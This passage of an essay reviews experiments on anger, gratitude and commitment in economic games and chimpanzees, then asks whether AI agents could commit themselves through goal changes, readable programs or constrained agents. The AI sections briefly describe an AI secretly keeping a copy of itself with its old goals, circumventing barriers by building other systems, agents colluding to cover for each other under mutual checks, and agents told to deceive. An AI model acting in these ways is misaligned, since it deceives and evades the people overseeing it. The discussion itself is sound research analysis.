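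In the ultimatum game with 4 euros, anger can be an advantage even if people judge it less accurately. Suppose a third of responders refuse anything under 2 euros and the rest accept 1, and that proposers offer 2 to people who look angry and 1 to people who look calm. If proposers judge both types correctly 60% of the time, the angry responders average 1.20 euros and the calm ones 1.40, because the angry ones get nothing whenever a proposer misjudges them. The angry responders earn more only if proposers are right more than two thirds of the time. The observers in *Predictably angry* fell slightly short of that, but they had only photographs to judge from.

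Our ancestors usually had more to judge each other by than a photograph or half an hour of conversation. Frank's question about the lost envelope concerns people one has known for years, and experimenters have hardly tested how well friends can predict each other. The few players in Brosig's experiment who already knew each other got every prediction right. In the first study by Sparks and colleagues, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, compared with 74.5% expected by chance. Even if friends are good judges, they may be relying on past behavior, and a selfish person can also build a good record if she expects to need it again.

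## Whether people act as if bound in experiments

Commitment theorists and sceptics agree that people refuse low offers and repay trust, so the evidence that could decide between them concerns when people do so. A threat to refuse is useful only against someone who could have offered more. If people refuse because they dislike inequality, they should refuse an unequal split however it came about. If refusing is a mistake people make because it costs them little, it should become rarer as it costs more.

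### Refusing an unfair offer

Cooper and Kagel (2009), in *Other Regarding Preferences*, report that proposers in the ultimatum game typically offer 40% to 50% of the money in rich countries. Responders refuse smaller shares so often that a proposer earns most by offering about 40% to 45%. In 1994, Robert Forsythe and colleagues took away the responder's right to refuse, to test whether such offers were simply generous. The most common offer fell from half the money to nothing. Some people still gave half, but most of the generosity seems to come from proposers expecting low offers to be refused, as it should if refusals work as a threat.

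People are more willing to accept offers when the sums are larger, but the change is too small to support the idea that refusals are mistakes. Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth ran an experiment in the Slovak Republic in which responders refused 26% of offers below half when the stakes were lowest and 14% when they were far higher. The average offer fell only slightly, from 45% to 43%. Anger that money can outweigh would produce this pattern.

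An updateless responder, as described earlier, would accept an unequal split set by a lottery. In 1995 Sally Blount tested a similar case. She asked people to state the smallest offer they would accept, and told them that the offer would come from the other player, from a computer choosing at random, or from a third person with nothing to gain. People would accept significantly less from the computer than from the other player. This counts against a simple dislike of inequality as the reason people reject offers, since the computer's splits were just as unequal.

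Blount's results for the third person are harder to explain as a threat. People demanded about as much when he proposed the split as when the other player did, even though refusing his split took money only from themselves and the other player, who had done nothing wrong. They seem to have objected to a human decision, whether or not they could hurt the person who made it.

Their demands also depended on how she put the question. In a second version, she told people beforehand that they would be responders and showed them the range of likely offers. The share who would accept $1 or less from the other player rose from under 35% to over 60%. In both versions, people stated their minimum before any offer could make them angry, so the experiment may measure what they think they should refuse more than it measures anger.

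Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher kept the offer the same, at 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and varied what else the proposer could have done.

| The proposer's only other option | Responders who refused 2 points |
|---|---|
| 5 for each | 44% |
| 2 for himself, 8 for her | 27% |
| None (he had to offer 2) | 18% |
| 10 for himself, nothing for her | 9% |

A responder who cared only about the final amounts would make the same decision in all four cases. So would one who refused by mistake, because refusing always loses her 2 points. The commitment theory explains why refusals are so rare in the last row. If the proposer's only alternative is to keep everything, a responder gains nothing from being known to refuse 2.

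But the theory does not explain the whole table. When his alternative is to give her 8, being known to refuse 2 would gain her 6 points, compared with 3 when the alternative is an equal split. A policy chosen for its advantages would therefore produce the most refusals in the second row. But people refused less often there, presumably because they don't blame a man for not taking the small share himself. And 18% refused when he had no choice at all, although no threat could have changed his offer. Anger at unfair treatment, along with some dislike of inequality, fits these results better than a calculated policy does.

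These experiments don't show where the anger came from. Someone whose feelings evolved for dealing with the same neighbours year after year would also blame people more than computers and consider what a person could have done instead.

### Refusals that hurt only the person who refuses

In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer loses her own share, but the proposer keeps his. Refusing makes the outcome more unequal without punishing the proposer. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues report in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) that 30% to 40% of responders refused unfair offers in this game, compared with 60% to 70% in the ultimatum game. About as many refused in a private version of the impunity game, in which the proposer never learned of the refusal. The people who refused in private cannot have been trying to equalise the payoffs or to send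 the proposer a message.

Yamagishi's group saw this as evidence for emotional commitment, since an angry person who stopped to ask whether her anger would achieve anything could be talked out of it. Experimenters at Utrecht University later got a very different result when 156 students played 24 ultimatum games and 24 impunity games with changing partners. Proposers chose between an equal split and an 80-20 split without knowing which game they were in, so responders had no reason to expect better offers in one than in the other. Responders refused 33% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game.

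Yet participants said that unfair offers made them angrier in the impunity game. The experimenters also recorded activity in the muscles that produce a frown, and found that frowning at an offer did not predict refusing it. They concluded that people refuse because they prefer to punish unfairness, not because emotion overrides self-interest.

The two results disagree about whether angry people refuse even when refusing is pointless. Pinker's comparison with a doomsday machine suggests that they should, as a third of Yamagishi's responders did. In Frank's version, Jones sues because letting the thief go would feel worse than losing $100. If suing could not affect the thief, Jones would have no such reason to give up the money, however angry he was. The Utrecht responders behaved this way. A preference for hurting people who treat one unfairly is an altered motive whether or not the person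 frowns, and it gives a proposer who knows about it the same reason to offer more.

An updateless responder would never refuse in the impunity game, because the proposer keeps his share either way and has no reason to care what she does. The Utrecht results come close to this, but Yamagishi's do not. Repetition may explain some of the difference, since someone who plays 24 impunity games in an hour has time to notice that refusing achieves nothing. In a commitment problem, the thief usually comes only once.

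### Repaying trust

James Cox published a similar test of the trust game in 2004. Trustors could send up to $10, which the experimenter tripled, and trustees could return as much as they liked. Trustors sent about $6 on average and trustees returned about $5. In a second version, the experimenter gave trustees the same sums that trustors had sent in the first, and their partners made no decisions. These trustees gave away about $2 on average.

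The $2 is ordinary generosity, or a wish to share with someone who has less. The other $3 seems to be a response to being trusted. Preferences that evolved for helping relatives would not produce this difference, since the partner is the same stranger and the money is the same in both versions. Gratitude as Hirshleifer describes it would, because it depends on what the other person has done.

The trustors still lost about a dollar each on average. If the trustees' gratitude was a commitment, it was too weak in this experiment to make trusting them profitable. The theory could still be right, because trustors could not identify the more grateful partners and choose them. The experiment therefore shows what gratitude cost the trustees, but not whether it could benefit them. Most anonymous experiments have the same limitation, because participants lack the information about each other that commitment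 needs to work.

If a single preference for fairness made people both refuse low offers and repay trust, the same people should do both. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012), also by Yamagishi's group, found that people who refused unfair offers were no more cooperative than others in other games. At Utrecht, though, responders whose other choices showed concern for their partners' earnings refused 46% of unfair offers, while more selfish responders refused 27%. Either result is consistent with the commitment theory, since selection could have favoured anger and gratitude separately.

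### Threats and promises between strangers

Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson combined the two games. An investor has 60 kronor, which she can keep or invest. If she invests, the money becomes 100 kronor, and her partner proposes how to divide it. If she rejects the proposal, both get nothing. If both care only about money, she will accept almost any offer, so he will offer her almost nothing. Expecting this, she keeps her 60 kronor.

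Messages changed how people played, even though players could break their word without penalty. When investors could threaten to refuse low offers, they received better ones, and more of them invested. When the partners could make promises, they kept them, and still more investors put their money in. People therefore act as if words can bind them, and others count on it. Experiments that forbid communication probably underestimate how well people can commit themselves.

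*Credible Threats* includes an exact statement of the theory of frustration introduced earlier, and a test of it. In the theory, a player's frustration is the difference between what she expected to earn and the most she can still get. She then acts as if she wanted to maximise

her own money − *θ* × her frustration × the other player's money,

where *θ* measures how strongly frustration makes her want to hurt him. In the game described earlier, she gets 13 if the first player shares. If he grabs, she can accept 3 and leave him 17, or punish him so that both get nothing. Suppose her *θ* is 0.03. If she was sure he would share, her frustration is 13 − 3 = 10, so accepting is worth 3 − 0.03 × 10 × 17 = −2.1 to her. Punishing is worth 0, so she punishes. If she expected him to grab, she isn't frustrated, accepting is worth 3, and she accepts.

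The experiment had 294 participants, who played 20 rounds for money with changing partners. Punishing cost the second player between $1 and $5. Whatever the cost, she would have earned $10 more if the first player had shared. The table covers the simpler of two versions of the game, without messages. Its last column gives the rate of punishment above which the first player would earn more on average by sharing.

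| She gives up by punishing | First players who shared | Grabs that were punished | Sharing is better for him above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 68% | 65% | 53% |
| $2 | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| $3 | 35% | 38% | 59% |
| $4 | 14% | 23% | 63% |
| $5 | 8% | 8% | 67% |

First players knew roughly what to expect, since they shared much less often as punishment became less likely. But punishment was common enough to make sharing the better choice only when punishing cost the second player $1.

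The table also suggests that motives rather than policies produce the commitment. A second player who could bind herself to punish every grab, and make this known, would gain $10 in every row. If she followed the best policy, she would therefore be as ready to punish a grab that left her $5 as one that left her $1. People were eight times as ready to punish when left $1, which is what we would expect if a few dollars could outweigh their motive to punish. Part of the difference may arise because being left $5 is less insulting.

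When second players could send a message first, sharing rose from 41% to 58% across both versions of the game. More than half of the messages were threats. In the simpler version, second players punished 43% of the grabs that followed a threat and 18% of those that followed other messages. Messages raised the second players' average earnings and lowered the first players', but together the two earned $1.05 more a round.

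This is some of the clearest evidence that threats can benefit those who make them, even among strangers, but it is weaker evidence that making a threat creates the anger behind it. Second players chose whether to threaten, and those who sent more threats also said they were more willing to punish unfairness, so the threats may only have revealed who was already inclined to punish. In support of the theory, second players who had expected more sharing were more likely to punish a grab, and those who reported more anger punished more often.

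Even so, 57% of the second players whose threats failed took the money. Their threats had looked like everyone else's, so the benefits in this experiment did not go only to people who were really committed.

### Angry faces and broken promises

An angry face might help people tell a serious threat from an empty one. Lawrence Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker tested this in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014). They had 870 people play an online ultimatum game over $1. Before making an offer, each proposer read a written demand and watched a short film supposedly of the responder, which always showed the same actress. The demand was for either 50% or 70% of the money, and the actress's face was either angry or neutral.

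Proposers offered more to a responder who looked angry when she demanded 70% of the money, but her expression made no difference when she demanded 50%. Reed and DeScioli explain that responders often refuse less than half, so a demand for 50% was believable on its own. Few people would give up half of the money because they had wanted 70%, so the larger demand needed something else to make it believable. If an angry face simply frightened people or made them want to please her, it should have raised offers in both cases. The pattern therefore favours the idea that anger makes threats credible.

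Two details weaken the case that the angry face worked as a guarantee. First, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, the expression raised offers even when proposers were told that it belonged to a "typical responder" and not to their own partner, but a guarantee should be evidence about the person who gives it. Second, Reed remarked that the expression had an effect even though the actress had faked it. If an actress can produce the face on request, proposers were responding to a sign that a mimic could also use, at least on film.

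Promises raise the same difficulty. In *Predictable and predictive emotions*, Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) had 229 pairs of strangers play a trust game. An investor could keep $5 or give it up, in which case the trustee received $20 and decided how much to return. Before the investor chose, the trustee completed a sentence promising to return a certain sum, but nobody would enforce the promise.

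Of the 229 trustees, 218 promised more than $5, and 87% of the investors who received such a promise trusted it. Of the trustees who received the money, 81% returned at least what they had promised, and 88.5% returned enough for the investor to make a profit. Trusting was therefore sensible, unlike in Cox's experiment. But since nearly every trustee made a promise, investors could not use promises to identify the honest ones. They could rely only on most people being honest, which protects a dishonest minority as well as rewarding everyone else.

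Afterwards, trustees who had broken their promises reported more guilt and shame, and less pride, than those who had kept them. The same pairs then played a second game they had not expected, and trustees could send a message before it began. Schniter and Sheremeta found that people's emotions after the first game helped predict who would apologise and which investors would trust again.

Guilt had not been strong enough to stop the promise-breakers, but it could still help to repair the damage. Schniter and Sheremeta hold that such emotions adjust how people behave in future dealings with the same partner. This is closer to the sceptics' account, in which repeated encounters shaped the emotions, than to Frank's. Repairing the damage is compatible with preventing it, since a person who knows she would feel guilty has a reason to keep her promise. But guilt that comes only after the offence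 cannot guarantee that a promise will be kept, and we cannot tell from a survey taken after the game whether the honest trustees had been avoiding guilt.

In an experiment Fehr and Fischbacher published in 2003, proposers in some ultimatum games could see which offers a responder had accepted or refused from other people. Responders demanded more when future proposers would see their decisions, so they were partly trying to build a reputation for toughness. They still refused some positive offers when no future proposer would see, which reputation does not explain. Selfish responders would also have little reason to build that reputation by imitating tough people if no one were really tough.

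A record of refusing offers helps a responder only when proposers cannot choose someone else. If they could choose, proposers would pick the most lenient responder, whereas trustors would pick the trustee who returns the most. Promises should therefore do better than threats when people can choose their partners. These experiments all measure monetary gains over about an hour. They can confirm that being believed is profitable, but a trait that is profitable in a laboratory may not have evolved for that reason.

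### Small-scale societies

Most participants in these experiments were students in rich countries. Joseph Henrich and colleagues took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and published the first results in 2001. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never refused an offer, although most of their offers were low. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half the money.

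An inborn threat to refuse less than a certain share would not vary this much. A threat meant to extract a better offer also could not explain why anyone refuses 60%. Henrich's team suggested that among the Au and Gnau, accepting a large gift obligates the recipient to the giver. Local norms evidently determine which offers are acceptable, as theorists of cultural group selection would expect.

This variation is compatible with the commitment theory if people inherit the capacity for anger and learn what to be angry about. The theory of frustration in *Credible Threats* would predict some of it. A Machiguenga responder who expects an offer of 20% is not frustrated by one, so she accepts. In a second round of experiments, published in 2006, people in every society became more likely to refuse as offers became more unequal, but refusal rates still varied widely between societies. A capacity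 that appears everywhere could be inherited, but every society could also have found it useful to teach.

An experiment by John Kagel and colleagues counts against the idea that people refuse offers and punish to uphold norms that benefit their group. Students divided chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. Proposers gave fewer chips to responders for whom each chip was worth more, whereas a norm that served the group would have given those responders more.

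In the other experiment, in Papua New Guinea, Helen Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr let an onlooker pay to punish someone who had given too little to another person. Onlookers punished more when the victim came from their own group, and the offender's group mattered much less. If the purpose of punishing were to keep the group's own members cooperative, onlookers should have concentrated on offenders from their own group. Being known to stand up for one's own people also protects them against outsiders, as a commitment to retaliate on their behalf would.

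### Chimpanzees

Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello adapted Falk's version of the game for chimpanzees in 2007. The proposer chose between two trays of raisins and pulled one halfway. The responder could then pull that tray the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it where it was. Responders accepted nearly every offer that contained any raisins for them, regardless of what the other tray had held. Proposers mostly chose the tray that was better for themselves.

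Darby Proctor, Frans de Waal and colleagues disputed this picture in 2013. Their chimpanzees chose between two tokens, one that gave both partners equal rewards and one that gave the chooser more. They tended to pick the equal token when they needed a partner's cooperation to exchange it, and the selfish one when they did not. Human children behaved similarly. Jensen's group and others replied that the choosers had no refusals to fear, because no chimpanzee in the new experiment had refused an offer either. The equal choices therefore do not look like a response to a threat.

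Chimpanzees live for years in groups whose members know one another well, and the animals in these experiments were not anonymous. If repeated dealings were enough to produce a habit of refusing unfair offers, chimpanzees should have it too. The commitment theory can explain why they don't, because a threat is useless against someone who cannot foresee it. Humans are unusually good at working out what others want and will do, and they can make plans and promises in words. But humans also differ from chimpanzees in having norms, teaching and much larger groups, so comparing the two species cannot single out one cause.

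Chimpanzees do get angry. In another experiment from 2007, Jensen, Call and Tomasello let a chimpanzee pull a rope that collapsed a table and sent another chimpanzee's food out of reach. Chimpanzees did this far more often when the other chimpanzee had stolen the food from them than when an experimenter had taken it and given it to the other chimpanzee. Like Blount's responders, they distinguished between a loss that another individual had caused and one that he had only benefited from. A desire to retaliate against thieves may therefore be older than the human habit of refusing unfair offers, and selection could have extended it to new situations without building a new way of making decisions.

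## Whether designed AI faces the same limits as evolution

Selection could favour anger or guilt only in animals that already had some of it. An engineer can plan ahead, and so could an AI able to rewrite its own software. If an AI would gain from being bound to a threat or a promise, it might change its goals to bind itself, or keep its goals and let others see how it makes decisions.

### Changing goals on purpose

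The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that capable AI systems will usually protect their goals. A system that loves books would resist coming to want to burn them, because it would then act against what it wants now. He allowed three exceptions, two of them obscure. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is a commitment. An AI in conflict with others could give itself the goal of retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating would leave it worse off, and then show them its new goals. They would leave it alone for the same reason that Smith leaves Jones's briefcase alone.

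A taste for retribution could be hard for an AI to undo. Omohundro's argument implies that the AI would keep it even after deterrence had failed, because it would judge any further change by goals that include retribution. A simple ban on changing its mind would bind it less well, since Omohundro expects an intelligent system to treat such a barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second system to do what it cannot do itself. But the AI could also plan a way to undo the taste for retribution. Before adopting it, the AI could hide a copy of itself that has the old goals and the power to restore them, and its opponents would have to rule this out before they believed the threat.

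Others might also pay or force an AI to change its goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) suggested that a system short of money might agree to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones. To stay out of prison, a criminal system might agree to value obeying the law.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) applies the idea to promises. An agent may miss good deals because partners don't trust it to keep its side. It might therefore make honouring its commitments a final goal, something it wants for its own sake, and let others verify the change. It would then resemble the guilt-prone trustee, except that it would have chosen this motive and could prove that it had it.

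Bostrom also noticed that an agent may not need to change its goals. He imagined an agent that adopts altruistic goals because its choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will choose the same. He wrote in a footnote that it might get an equivalent result by acting at each moment as if it had those goals. Promises may work the same way. If partners can inspect an AI to verify its goals, they may also be able to verify its decision procedure, and then it can commit itself without changing its goals.

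### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other player's program and then acts. The players are in a program equilibrium if neither could do better by submitting a different program.

CliqueBot, the simplest example, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In Frank's prisoner's dilemma, two CliqueBots earn 4 each. Anyone who submits a different program against CliqueBot earns at most 2, so players who care only about their payoffs have no reason to switch and can cooperate in a one-shot game without needing guilt. A mimic can't exploit CliqueBot, because a program with the same text acts the same way.

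CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so even an extra space in the other program's text could make it defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if someone in another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions will defect against each other.

Another kind of program searches for a mathematical proof that the other player will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two of these programs cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains. They do so even though each seems to need a proof about the other that depends on a proof about itself. Nobody can exploit these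 programs, because they cooperate only when they have proved that the other player will too. But as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network.

A program can instead run the other player's program. If both programs do this, each runs the other in an endless loop. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem for two players with a program that cooperates without running the other program with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs it and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so all the others do too. A player who always defects against this program earns 6 with 5% probability and 2 otherwise, or 2.2 on average, which is less than the 4 from mutual cooperation. The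 program also responds the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, even if their code differs.

With three players, each program would have to run two others, starting 1.9 new simulations on average, so the simulations could multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program first draw a random number that fixes how many rounds of play it will simulate. The program then makes the others it runs simulate fewer rounds, until the number reaches zero and they act without simulating anyone. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Without a shared source, they can sustain only some of these outcomes.

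In one example, a trust game, the trustor can hand over 3 dollars, and the trustee then receives 6 and returns either 2 or 4. A trustee whose guilt makes her return 4 every time earns 2. With the new programs, there is an equilibrium in which the trustor always hands over his money and the trustee returns 4 only about half the time, so she earns about 3 on average. The trustor's program can check her program's choices over several simulated rounds to make sure she doesn't keep the larger share too often. Oesterheld's original program checks only one choice, so it cannot distinguish a permitted refusal from a breach. In this game, a decision procedure can bind the trustee more precisely than guilt does and earn her more money.

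All of this assumes that the program a player reads is the one the other player will run. If the other player could swap programs afterward, they would be like an owner who shows a rival one contract and signs another.

### Which constraints carry over

Even if programs can commit themselves in theory, the limits that may have kept evolution from building procedures for commitment could also apply to AI. That depends largely on whether someone writes the program by hand or trains a neural network, whose dispositions come from many small adjustments rather than explicit instructions.

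| Suggested limit on evolution | Hand-written code | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning takes too much energy | Applies to proofs and simulations | Applies if it has to simulate other networks |
| Knowledge is hard to build in | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Each small step has to help | Does not apply | Applies in part |
| Abstract rules are hard to encode | Does not apply | Applies in part |
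| Others cannot read a decision procedure | Applies in part | Mostly applies |

Comparing two texts, as CliqueBot does, takes almost no computing, but simulation can take a great deal. The programs that Cooper and colleagues designed are certain to finish, but their average running time can be infinite unless they reuse stored results from earlier simulations. Predicting a large network by running it could take as much computing as the network uses. Designers can buy more computers, though, whereas the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. They can also add storage easily, which weakens the idea, tested by DiGiovanni and colleagues, that one general preference is easier to maintain than a separate habit for every game.

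Building knowledge into AI is no longer a serious obstacle. Programmers can write down what they know, and language models learn much of it from text. For example, a model can learn that people avoid cheats without evolving over generations.

A programmer can also write a whole rule at once, even if half of it would be useless on its own. Training is more like selection, because it usually moves a network towards higher reward in small steps. It might therefore miss a rule that is beneficial only when complete, just as selection may have missed weak guilt in the trust game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) mentions an experiment in which agents that learned from rewards, and could see each other's strategies, failed to settle on cooperation. But trainers, unlike selection, can reward a network for keeping promises even when breaking them would benefit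 it more.

Language models can follow an abstract rule stated in plain words, but their training also leaves them with inclinations. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that Claude remained cooperative even when instructed to be selfish, while GPT-4o followed its instructions perfectly but was very sensitive to the language they were written in. An inclination that survives contrary instructions works rather like guilt. It could reassure a partner who knows the model has it but fears that the model's owner has told it to cheat.

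These inclinations do not fully match human ones. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of twelve models made ultimatum offers that matched the human average of 40%. People cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time in prisoner's dilemma experiments, but every model cooperated either far more often or never. The ability to judge people may therefore not carry over to judging an AI.

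Even hand-written code can be hard to read. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Their attempts to analyse it failed so badly that the top three finishers were programs that ignored the code and played at random. A trained network is even harder to read, because its behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers that nobody wrote to be read.

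Others may not even have those numbers. Duclaux and colleagues note that a partner may only be able to question a deployed model, or may know only which company built it. They modelled this by giving each program incomplete information about its opponent. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain and the more of it survived selection. Similarly, the sellers' taste for selling grew stronger as rivals saw it more often. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about unwanted cooperation, such as two AI agents covering for each other when they are supposed to check each other's work. To prevent this, a designer might want to stop agents from reading each other.

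### What AI agents do when they can read each other

Capable reasoning alone does not make AI agents cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a version of the trust game. When the games were played only once, all the recent models always defected. The study then added devices that make cooperation rational, such as repeated play, reputations, mediators who act for any player who delegates to them, and contracts that transfer payments between players. Contracts and mediators were the most effective, and simulated selection for higher payoffs increased cooperation further. These devices work from outside the agents, as the house buyer's bet does.

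Other experiments gave agents information about how their partners decide. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models can understand strategies written as code. They collected 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even after the researchers scrambled every name in the code.

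If o4-mini was equally accurate about cooperative and uncooperative programs, it recognised cooperative programs at more than five times the rate at which it mistook uncooperative ones for cooperative. Conditional cooperators in Frank's game need a threefold ratio when half the population defects, and people judging strangers do not reach it. o4-mini exceeded that ratio, but only on programs that nobody had written to fool a reader.

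In the next experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten stages, after seeing the opponent's previous program. Agents instructed to deceive wrote more programs designed to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of selection based on the prisoner's dilemma results, a population of cooperative agents could persist, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, those that simply maximised their payoffs took over.

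These results provide little evidence about one-shot commitment, because each program played ten rounds against the same opponent. Simple strategies like tit for tat worked well, and after the first stage the agents' programs relied less on reading code and more on what had happened so far.

In Glass's experiment, which did not depend on repeated play, nine strategies met in pairs, each written as a short document in plain English. One strategy in each pair was the dictator and either split 60 units equally or took them all, and the recipient had no way to respond. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied the dictator's strategy. Taking everything was better for the dictator in that match, but when other strategies were dictators, their choices could depend on its document.

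The winner shared if and only if the recipient would share with it, and eight of the nine strategies, including the winner itself, shared with it. The strategy that always took everything came last, since only the strategy that always shared gave it anything. The one that always shared came second to last, partly because another strategy punished it for supporting exploiters. When the winner met itself, each copy's choice depended on the other's, so the rule allowed both to share or both to take. The proof-seeking programs need a theorem to settle which happens, but the language model simply judged that the two would share.

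The conditions favoured cooperation. Glass valued each extra unit less than the one before, so the benefit of receiving one share roughly equalled a dictator's loss from sharing five times. Mimicry was also impossible, because each player's published document determined what it did. In other settings, an agent might publish one document and follow another.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models only a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly they and their partner made decisions. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of the nine models almost always defected in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With the score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, becoming fully cooperative somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at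 100%.

The models that cooperated mostly gave self-interest as their reason. They often treated the score as the probability that the partner would choose as they did, much as a functional agent would. With Frank's payoffs, a player should cooperate if that probability is above 50%, assuming that a partner who doesn't match her will defect whatever she does. If she assumes that such a partner will do the opposite of what she does, the probability has to be above 75%. The models made both assumptions, though the first was more common.

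This is some evidence that AI agents can cooperate through their reasoning, with no change in what they want. But the models were easy to mislead, in ways a mimic could exploit. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Models that read a partner's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves tended to rate it very high.

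### An AI that cannot defect

People might also use AI to commit themselves. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Each person chooses either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, and both see the other's choice before playing. A selfish person who chooses the moral AI must also cooperate, so they cannot use that choice to exploit a partner. In practice, partners would need proof of the restriction. Ao and Wu point to a new standard under which AI agents publish a card listing their identity and capabilities, but the card does not certify what an agent is unable to do.

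In their example, cheating a cooperator earns 5, mutual cooperation earns 3, mutual defection earns 1 and being cheated earns 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra satisfaction of 3 from mutual cooperation, so it is worth 6 to them. Nobody can tell which type another person is.

Let *x* be the share of conditional cooperators. Without AI, if the other conditional cooperators cooperate, a conditional cooperator expects 6*x* from cooperating and 5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x* from defecting, so she cooperates only if *x* is at least 1/2. Below that share, everyone defects and earns 1.

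A visible moral AI lowers the share of conditional cooperators, *x*, needed for cooperation. Suppose everyone else has an unconstrained AI and expects defection. A conditional cooperator who switches to the moral AI loses 1 whenever she meets a selfish person, who cheats her. But other conditional cooperators see that she must cooperate and prefer to cooperate with her, which raises her satisfaction from 1 to 6 when she meets them. Switching is worthwhile if 5*x* > 1 − *x*, or *x* > 1/6. When *x* is between 1/6 and 1/2, the moral AI therefore produces cooperation that people's hidden preferences could not sustain.

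Selection then works against the people who want the moral AI. When conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population, 70% of them use it. These users earn 1.20 on average, and the remaining conditional cooperators earn 1.56. Selfish people earn 2.12, because they cheat everyone who has a moral AI. All three groups earn more than the 1 they would get without it, but selfish people gain the most, so their share of the population grows. Conditional cooperators decline to 1/6 of the population. By then nobody uses the moral AI, and everyone defects and earns 1 again.

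Ao and Wu also examined what happens when the moral AI is harder to see or sometimes fails to restrain its user. The table applies their formulas to the same example.

| The moral AI | Share of conditional cooperators at which its use ends |
|---|---|
| Always visible and always binding | 1/6 |
| Visible half the time | 1/3 |
| Leaves its user free to defect 20% of the time | 1/7 |

When partners often fail to recognize the moral AI, its users receive less cooperation and give it up sooner, so more conditional cooperators remain. A small leak has the opposite effect. Partners still trust the AI, but it sometimes lets its users protect themselves by defecting, so it stays attractive for longer and selection reduces conditional cooperators further.

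The outcome can change if people can refuse a partner. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone earns 3, so selection favours neither type. In other equilibria, selfish people earn more. If refusing leaves each person with 0.5, these can arise even when conditional cooperators make up only 1/12 of the population, a share at which nobody would use the moral AI if refusal were impossible.

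Selfish people profit in the basic model because the moral AI cooperates with everyone, including those who are free to cheat it. They could not exploit an AI that cooperated only with others under the same restriction. They would have reason to adopt such an AI, since they would earn 3 with it and 1 without it. Ao and Wu do not include this AI among the choices, so their result is a warning about unconditional cooperation more than about visible commitment.
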